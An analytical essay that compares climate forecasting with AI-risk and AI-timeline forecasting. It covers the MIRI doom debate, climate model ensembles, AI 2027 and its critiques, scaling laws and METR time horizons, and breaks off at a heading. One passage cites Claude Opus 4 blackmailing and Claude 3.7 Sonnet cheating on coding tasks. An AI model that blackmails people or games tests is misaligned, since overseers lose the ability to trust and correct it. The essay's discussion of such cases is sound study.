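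Quirk agrees that people should not build superintelligence but objects that the physics examples imply the certainty of a natural law. The book itself mentions an easy call that failed. In 1972 a flight attendant named Vesna Vulović was in an airliner that broke up in mid-air. Anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived.

Chess comes closer to the subject because it involves an opponent. An ordinary player cannot guess the next moves of Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, but can be sure of losing to it. Chess ratings put a number on this. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

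1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. A lead of 2,000, which is roughly Stockfish's over a decent club player, gives 0.99999.

That figure is based on a huge number of recorded games. Stockfish's programmers also wrote its goal into its code, and the two sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster who began a slow game a queen ahead would usually beat Stockfish. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with control of the power stations and chip factories, so a forecaster would need to know how much more skilled the AI would have to be to overcome that advantage.

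### The exchange under MIRI's strategy

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba announced in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, commenters on the post argued at length about whether end states are easier to predict than the paths to them.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, started the exchange. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, while he understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI. He complained that MIRI rarely predicted anything new that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could test its theory in time. He knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between, but called it a cop-out because nearer events are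 usually easier to forecast.

A commenter replied that the answer was quite standard, since people can make reasonable predictions of the climate in 2100 but cannot predict the weather two months ahead.

Another commenter pointed out that people who make predictions about 2100 almost always make them about 2040 and 2070 as well, and would look suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear on the way, though perhaps not its colour. A sound theory of an end state usually predicts something about what comes before, even if it doesn't predict everything. The commenter took no position on whether MIRI had failed that test.

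One participant doubted that the test would help, because a correct theory of AI catastrophe might predict no warning signs until it was too late to act. The participant expected a fairly safe chatbot that could do many office jobs to arrive before anything deadly, but suspected that being right about this would persuade nobody. Bayes' theorem supports that suspicion, because many optimists also expected such a chatbot, so its arrival would hardly change the odds between the two views.

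Barnett answered that the climate comparison confuses averages with distance in time. Scientists can predict the climate of 2100 better than the weather on one day because climate is an average, but they cannot predict it better than the climate of 2040, just as a ten-day weather forecast is no better than a three-day one. He was right about temperature, and his point weakens the analogy more than he spelled out, because human extinction could happen only once and a forecaster therefore has no set of cases over which chance events would average out.

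A commenter then offered a case in which the later date is easier to predict. Suppose the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse by 2095, with a median date of 2050. A forecaster can then be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still exist in 2040. The dates are doubtful, since the IPCC's 2021 assessment had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen this century, but the logic is sound. If an event can happen at any time and can't be undone, such as extinction, the chance that it has happened can only rise over time.

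The same commenter's radioactive atom is a purer example. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is

(1/2)^60 = 2^(−60) ≈ 9 × 10^(−19)

which is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can state this number because they know the decay law. The atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute, however long it has already lasted, and they have measured that chance. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the atom belongs to a stable isotope and will never decay. Its chance of surviving the hour becomes

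0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−60) ≈ 0.1

Waiting longer makes no difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about which kind of atom it is. The case for AI doom has the same weakness. If its account of how AI systems acquire goals has a fair chance of being wrong, more time and more routes to disaster do not reduce that chance.

The commenter's other examples were Stockfish and chemistry, where the stable products of a reaction are easy to predict but the intermediate states are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted the chemistry example because theory and experiment both give strong reasons to expect an equilibrium. But he had seen no compelling argument for a particular equilibrium after AGI that would depend very little on how people developed AGI. Even if such an equilibrium existed, he added, it would take further evidence to show that everyone is dead in it.

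He rejected the chess example as too vague. It assumes that the AI wants to win and that the game is zero-sum, with all of humanity on one side and all AI systems on the other. It also leaves open whether winning means killing everyone or merely ending up with more resources.

Others questioned whether anyone can predict the climate of 2100. One commenter noted that this requires claims about carbon emissions until then, the kind of detail Barnett was asking MIRI for. Another thought that fusion power, deliberate cooling of the planet or AGI could make any such prediction wrong. Both commenters were asking for Lorenz's first kind of prediction, whereas climate projections are the second kind.

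### Whether anyone can test the claim in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discussed the dispute with Barnett in person and posted his conclusions in the same thread. He argued that if MIRI's theory and its optimistic rivals predict the same things until it is too late, the rivals are equally untestable, which is bad luck for everyone and not evidence against MIRI. Someone objected that no day without Jesus's return can refute "Jesus will come again", whereas his return tomorrow would refute its denial. Kokotajlo replied that each day without his return is slight evidence against the claim.

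Kokotajlo is right that being hard to test does not make a theory false. But if no observation so far favours either theory, any confidence has to come from the arguments alone, and 80% is high when nobody has tested their main premises.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, later made the demand more exact. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and do not require a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite earlier systems. They say, for example, that blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet are just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human, so the evidence fits human drives better. Neither side states how often its theory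 predicts such behaviour, so it is hard to say how much these cases should change anyone's view.

In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that greater intelligence makes a system harder to predict. Suppose someone had a fairly simple procedure for determining with certainty whether a highly intelligent system would act safely. The system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think this is impossible, because the only way to find out what conclusion a set of reasons supports is to weigh them, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

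They also consider the reply that nobody needs to predict the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because knowing that it aims to win is enough. They answer that a forecaster also has to predict what a trained system will aim for. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, and may cover the ground with red paint if it later gets some.

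Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their argument rules out only certainty. People can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner, so prediction with high probability may still be possible. They decline to give any probability of catastrophe, yet maintain that their argument makes catastrophe more likely. These positions seem hard to reconcile. If nobody can foresee what a more intelligent system will do, that is a reason to doubt both assurances of safety and the claim that extinction is easy to predict.

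### What the AI argument would have to show

As its title suggests, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a prediction of Lorenz's second kind. It assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence with something like current methods, and states the result. For this to work, the assumed condition has to determine the result more or less regardless of the details, as putting an ice cube in hot water determines that it will melt. There also has to be a tested law or a long record showing that the condition does this, and any outside interference has to be negligible or part of the stated conditions.

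Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to meeting these requirements on the question of who would win. A superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity and had time to prepare could try many methods, and would need only one to succeed. Quirk accepts this part of the case. Although the argument rests on analogies, such as the Aztecs facing guns, and there is no record of such contests from which to calculate odds, it does not depend on any single story of how humanity would lose.

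Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that nearly every way of building a superintelligence would produce one whose goals are fatal to people. Barnett and colleagues think the outcome depends heavily on the details. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through genes, so they expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what developers get. They also expect companies to find and fix faults over many versions, as carmakers did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes tested on weak systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat people. Neither side has a tested law that would settle this, and in Lorenz's terms nobody knows whether the system is transitive.

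Barnett's estimate of less than 20% isn't based on a known equilibrium either. Yudkowsky and Soares tell unconvinced readers that they should at least see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine." This claim is much weaker than the book's title, and the arguments support it far better.

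## Simulation models of the climate and of AI progress

Climate scientists and AI forecasters who want to predict dates and amounts write computer programs that start from recent conditions and calculate forward step by step, because no formula gives the state of the world in 2050. A climate model contains far more physics than any model of AI progress, but both can have structural errors, which are errors in a model's form that better parameter values cannot remove.

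### How a climate model computes a projection

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. If the cells are one degree across and stacked in 40 layers, there are 360 × 180 × 40 of them, or about 2.6 million. The model stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell, and uses a similar grid for the ocean's currents, temperature and salinity.

The program then advances the simulated time by perhaps 20 minutes. It first calculates how air flows between neighbouring cells, using the equations for momentum, mass, energy and water. Parameterizations estimate the effects of clouds and of turbulence near the ground, and the program also calculates how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer absorbs. The air exchanges heat and water with the ocean, ice and land below it. The results are the starting point for the next step, and simulating a century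 takes about 2.6 million steps. Halving the width of the cells requires roughly eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many columns of air and each time step must be half as long.

To make a projection, modellers first run the program for several simulated centuries under the conditions of 1850, until the temperature stops drifting. They then run it from 1850 to the recent past with the observed changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and sunlight, and continue to 2100 with the greenhouse gases specified by a scenario. The projected warming is the difference between the average temperatures of two periods, such as 2081–2100 and 1850–1900. Modellers usually repeat the run from slightly different starting states, because each run has its own random weather.

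Nobody types climate sensitivity into the program. To find a model's value, modellers commonly quadruple the carbon dioxide overnight, run the program for 150 years and fit a line:

N = F − λΔT

N is the energy imbalance, F the initial forcing, ΔT the warming so far and λ the extra heat the planet loses per degree of warming. Suppose the imbalance starts at 8 watts per square metre and has fallen to 2 after 4.5 °C of warming. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 6 °C. Doubling CO₂ produces about half this forcing, so it would eventually cause 3 °C of warming.

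Modellers can still influence a climate model's results. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described in 2020 how the developers of a German model had adjusted its clouds to lower its climate sensitivity to about 3 °C, so that it would match the observed warming. Because of this adjustment, the match is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

### What many models together can show

In 2005, David Stainforth and colleagues used volunteers' home computers to run more than 2,000 versions of one climate model, each with different values for parameters governing clouds and rain. Climate sensitivity ranged from less than 2 °C to more than 11 °C. Such an ensemble (a set of runs or models used together) shows how much the results depend on the parameters. But every version used the same equations, so the ensemble can't show whether those equations are wrong.

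Scientists compare climate models built by different groups. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project has asked modelling groups around the world to run the same experiments with the same inputs and publish the results in a common format. Around 50 groups took part in the sixth round, which the IPCC drew on in 2021. All of them run the experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide, and outsiders can download the output and look for faults.

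Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because groups borrow one another's code and ideas. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of climate models from similarities in their output, and models that shared an ancestor or a component ended up close together. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler had estimated in 2011 that 24 models from an earlier round were worth only about eight independent ones. A simple formula illustrates how little overlap that takes:

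n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With 24 models and a correlation of just 0.09, n_eff is about 8. Adding more models at the same correlation cannot raise n_eff above 1/0.09, or about 11.

The sixth round also made it hard to keep weighting all models equally, because its most sensitive models, known as "hot" models, raised any simple average. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned that researchers outside climate physics were using such averages and overestimating future warming. They recommended leaving out models whose transient climate response lay outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C, or studying the effects of a given amount of warming regardless of when it occurs.

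In at least one case scientists found the cause. Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran an American model, CESM2, under ice age conditions, and it cooled by more than 11 °C, whereas evidence from the period suggests about 6 °C. They traced most of the excess to the treatment of ice in clouds, including an inappropriate cap on the number of ice particles. When they removed the cap and shortened the time step for cloud processes, the model's sensitivity fell from over 5 °C to about 4 °C. Twentieth-century warming alone had not exposed the fault, and they found it only by using evidence from a climate very different from the one the developers had tuned the model to.

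### From available computation to a date

Models of AI progress are much newer. Brundage (2015) complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that claims about the pace of AI were rarely specific enough for anyone to check their assumptions or extend them into the future. He proposed explicit models in which better hardware and human research effort both drive progress, and faster hardware also speeds up research by allowing more experiments. Most later models have this general structure.

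The first to become influential was the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Its main quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra estimated how much it would take to train a transformative AI, how much developers already had, and how fast the supply was growing. In outline:

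years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra used several biology-based guesses for the amount needed, ranging from the computation a brain performs as a person grows up to the computation all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. She weighted these guesses and got a probability distribution over dates, with a median around 2050.

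The forecast date depends most on the assumed growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also wrote the story in *AI 2027*, puts Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute at about 3.6 times a year and the later observed rate at 10.7. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra started from six image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, and then slowed the rate to allow for harder problems. Her estimate was an improvement of about 30% a year, while the observed rate was 200%. She had told readers that she spent less time on this component than on any other.

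Sarma and colleagues stress a different weakness, that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. This looks overstated. At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error in the compute needed moves the date by less than two years, so shifting it by a decade would take an error of more than five orders of magnitude. The estimates do differ by more than that, since evolution involved vastly more computation than one childhood. But Astral Codex Ten notes that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

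Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out that Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. The model's range of dates therefore left out the uncertainty that turned out to matter most.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, kept the compute requirement and added a feedback loop. AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and in research, and the extra research improves both chips and algorithms. A standard equation for research of this kind is

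growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to S, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

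Until AI can do every task, the remaining human work limits progress. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 90% of them without human labor, people can concentrate on the other 10%, and research goes at most ten times as fast. At 20% automation, the limit is 1.25 times. The main output of Davidson's model is the time AI takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, which depends mainly on how much more effective compute full automation needs. If it needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the interval is four years, before counting any feedback from AI speeding up research. There is little evidence for the size of that compute factor. Sarma and colleagues say that the uncertain rate and ceiling of research automation "dominate the output".

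According to the review of earlier models in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model projected AGI in about 2040 with the values he chose. When later users entered newer data on compute and algorithms, the date moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI released in 2025, includes this mechanism in a model of the whole economy. It is an integrated assessment model, which links an economy to a technical process. Each year the economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI, including chips and research. Spending on AI raises effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. AI workers then add to output, and the cycle repeats. The program calculates the investment path that makes a representative household best off over time, so it also produces figures for wages and economic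 growth.

GATE's date for full automation depends mainly on how much effective compute full automation requires, which is estimated from comparisons with the brain, as in Davidson's model. With median values, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. It also makes the strong assumption that investors plan optimally, while real investors may spend much less or in a different order. Neither Davidson nor the GATE team claims that their model describes the period after full automation well.

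### The AI 2027 model and its critic

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that tests of AI systems had become a better guide than the brain. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timeline model behind *AI 2027* to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI company's coding some 30 times as fast as its staff. The simpler of its two versions used METR's time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate. It started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set the required horizon at a month and a half, while Lifland set it at ten years. The program drew parameter values at random many times to produce a range of dates.

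Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model's description contained no equation for it, so a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked one out, in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). With the forecasters' central values it is equivalent to

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

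where t is in months. After 36 months the horizon is about five working years. Eight months later it is more than nine million, and at 45 months it is infinite. The initial 15 minutes has no effect on when that happens, since the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months from any starting point. As titotal noted, an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

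The curve that the forecasters called exponential grew faster than an exponential, because the program separately assumed that AI was speeding up research. Run backwards, that part of the program implied that research went at about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025, though Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped research up by only 3 to 30%. The more elaborate version of the model was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had estimated by judgement. The team had also widely shared a graph that did not come from the model.

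To show how little the data restricted the answer, titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's eleven measurements, if one accepted a plausible reason for ignoring some of them.

| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with Jurkovic's values and faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
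| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in detail and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They defended using judgement where data were missing, because they would otherwise have had to leave out factors they considered important, and they called their model the least bad one available. They found acceleration plausible because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They first said the critique would not change their median date much, but later edited this to say that it might.

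An outsider who had run the code praised the critique in *The practical value of flawed models*, having already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomed the critique but said that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That is a fair point about the details, but it doesn't justify the 10%. The argument about 1,000-year tasks is a reason to expect some acceleration, but not that particular number, which largely determined the date.

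### From one model to the next

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model first estimates when AI will automate a company's coding, and then when AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Its third stage estimates how fast AI improves itself after that. The inputs include compute, the number of human researchers and the trend in time horizons, and the model produces full trajectories of AI progress over time.

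With Lifland's values, the central date for a superhuman coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research. The old model had inadvertently assumed that better software never gets harder to find, equivalent to setting β to zero in the equation above, and a programming bug had also exaggerated the speedup. Accounting for the computing power that experiments use added another year, as did slower projected growth in compute and staff. The rest came from new parameter values. Overall, the changes to the model were mostly structural, and the forecasters say these changes altered their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

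The shape of the trend still mattered a great deal. With Kokotajlo's values, replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034. Once coding is automated, the outcome depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In Lifland's median case it does not, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster.

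In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two further ways to date automated coding, one from AI company revenue and one from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The team also published a three-parameter version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part of it above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

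5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

which ends in mid-2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods use mostly the same program. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, though its members tried not to look at results while choosing values. The formula for related climate models applies here too, and the effective number of independent methods may be close to one.

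Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had a probability below 4%. They kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median date later, because it implied slower growth between May and November than in most of the remaining simulations.

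Filtering runs this way is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the equations are right. If they are wrong, the surviving runs may have matched the estimate for the wrong reason. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, which might not be true. Lifland and colleagues recognize the problem and looked for errors in the model, but reached no firm conclusion. They also compared its dates with simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The estimate they filtered on is also uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

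### What a wrong equation does

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. A mathematical proof concerns a closed system, in which everything relevant is given, but the Earth is an open system, so modellers never know all the inputs and have to add assumptions about whatever they cannot measure. If a prediction fails, any of the inputs or assumptions may be wrong, and if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out. Different models can also fit the same observations equally well, as titotal's curves do. Oreskes and her co-authors thought that successful predictions can still support a model, but only by degrees.

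Their argument applies at least as well to AI models, since companies, investors and governments are about as open a system as one could find. But it does not make the two fields equally well grounded, because evidence can support a model strongly or weakly. Reproducing an ice age is a much harder test for a climate model than fitting eleven data points is for a curve with several adjustable parameters.

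Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect, the error growth that Lorenz studied, by running a model from many starting states and treating the spread of results as probabilities. In several papers from 2013 on, Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth argued that this fails when the model's equations are slightly wrong, because the whole set of runs can drift away from the true outcome. They call this the hawkmoth effect.

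A textbook equation for an animal population shows how fast a small mistake can grow. Let x be the population as a share of its maximum, and let the model be

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Suppose that in reality each result is the model's result multiplied by 1 − 0.01x, which lowers it by at most 1%. If both start from exactly 0.3, then after two generations the model gives 0.538 and the real value is 0.540, but after eight the model gives 0.45 and the real value is 0.11. Frigg, Smith, Seamus Bradley and Hailiang Du ran a similar experiment with sets of starting points, in which gamblers who used the slightly wrong model to set their odds tended to go bankrupt.

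They applied their criticism to UKCP09, a set of British government projections that gave probabilities for local weather late this century on a 25-kilometre grid. They accepted that people are warming the planet, but doubted that anyone could justify such detailed probabilities when all the models share known faults.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that we can learn little about climate models from a population equation chosen for its chaotic behaviour. In a later paper, Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas argued that no mathematical result shows that the hawkmoth effect is common, and that its strength depends on what counts as a small change to an equation. Global temperature is also unlikely to show the effect, because the planet's energy budget limits how far an average can drift. I think the critics have the stronger general argument, but that the warning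 about detailed local probabilities still holds.

Models of AI progress are not chaotic in this way, but small differences in how they fit past data can also lead to very different forecasts. In one of titotal's examples, two three-parameter curves fit METR's data almost equally well, yet by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. AI forecasting has no constraint like the climate's energy budget that would rule out either result.

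In 2009, the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed that scientists ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is true, since every model gets something wrong. A model that simulates regional rainfall poorly may still be adequate for estimating global warming to within half a degree. Evidence for a model's adequacy has to bear on the purpose, so a good match with past temperatures supports some uses of a model and not others.

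AI models are adequate for showing which assumptions a date depends on, because a critic can change one and see how the date moves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out both the full automation of coding and superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at the rates of early 2026. A forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on those two features, although both models depend on growth continuing. No comparable evidence shows that either model is adequate for choosing between 2027 and 2032. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

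### A field with few modellers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, conclude that AGI forecasting "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection or pandemic preparedness modeling" than weather forecasting or economics. They find that single teams or individuals produce the influential models, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them, look for coding errors or build competing versions. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The finding that outside scrutiny is lacking is easy to check against the public record and holds up fairly well, though titotal's critique and METR's smaller model are examples of such scrutiny.

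Charney's panel had global climate models from just two groups, led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen, but it could check them against basic physics and each other. AI forecasters have a similar number of serious models but no agreed theory to check them against. They also have no shared experiment like the one in which climate modelers abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide in each model. Such an experiment would show whether two forecasting models disagree about how AI responds to more compute or only about how much compute there will be.

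## Measured trends and how far they can be extended

The models in the previous section take measured trends as inputs. Many forecasters skip the modelling and extend the trends directly. Climate scientists could do the same with the temperature record, and their forecasts would probably be fairly accurate for the next decade or two. Whether this method is good enough for AI depends on what the trends measure and what keeps them rising.

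### The warming record

The usual instrumental record of global temperature starts in 1850. Weather stations, ships and buoys supply the readings, and researchers convert each one into a difference from the normal temperature for that place and time of year. A mountain station and one in the valley below can then be averaged together, because they warm by similar amounts even though the mountain station is colder. Several groups in different countries calculate the global average separately, and their results for recent decades are nearly the same.

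One hot year is a poor guide to the trend. El Niño helped push 2024 more than 1.5 °C above late nineteenth-century levels, so climate scientists also estimate how much of the warming people have caused. Piers Forster, a lead author of the IPCC chapter on the Earth's energy budget, leads a yearly update of these estimates. The 2025 edition put human-caused warming at 1.36 °C in 2024 and its recent rate at 0.27 °C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. In 2018 the IPCC had put the rate at 0.2 °C a decade.

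### Compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the AI measure closest to a physical quantity. Researchers estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the rule that training takes about six operations per model parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. According to Sarma and colleagues, training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months.

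In a scaling law, loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss fell as a power of compute. The exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models.

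That advice turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow together. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used the same compute. They fitted this curve:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between N and D, lowers the loss to 1.86, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. Researchers who later refitted the same data estimated the constant at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so the shape of the curve is better established than its constants.

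### Time horizons and the Epoch index

To find an AI system's time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a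 third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

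The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale with a method that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. In its basic form the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark becomes too easy.

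The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and by 16.4 a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Naam notes that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has corresponded to a gain of about five points. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's figure, though both measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics.

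### Extending the lines

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so going from 27 hours to a work-year takes log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2, doublings. The time for warming to reach 2 °C is the remaining 0.64 °C divided by the yearly rate.

| Line | Rate | Time to threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 27 to 2,000 hours | doubles every 3.6 months | 22 months | autumn 2028 |
| Time horizon, 27 to 2,000 hours | doubles every 7 months | 43 months | mid-2030 |
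| Warming, 1.36 to 2 °C | 0.27 °C a decade | 24 years | 2048 |
| Warming, 1.36 to 2 °C | 0.2 °C a decade | 32 years | 2056 |

Using the older rate nearly doubles the wait for AI and adds about a third to the wait for 2 °C of warming. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found an even faster recent warming rate, about 0.35 °C a decade since 2015, after removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the record. That rate would bring the 2 °C date forward to about 2043.

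On a logarithmic scale, where the AI trend is straight, extending it is no larger an extrapolation than extending the warming trend to 2 °C. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, so the series has already been through more than 15 doublings. Multiplying the horizon by 74 would take about six more, extending the series by about 40%. Going from 1.36 to 2 °C extends the warming so far by 47%. However, the AI series covers far fewer years, and METR changed its tasks along the way.

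The thresholds also differ in what reaching them would mean. Two degrees of warming is the same physical condition whenever it occurs. An AI system with a 2,000-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a well-specified software project that would take a skilled newcomer a year, which falls well short of AGI as defined here.

### When a trend breaks upward

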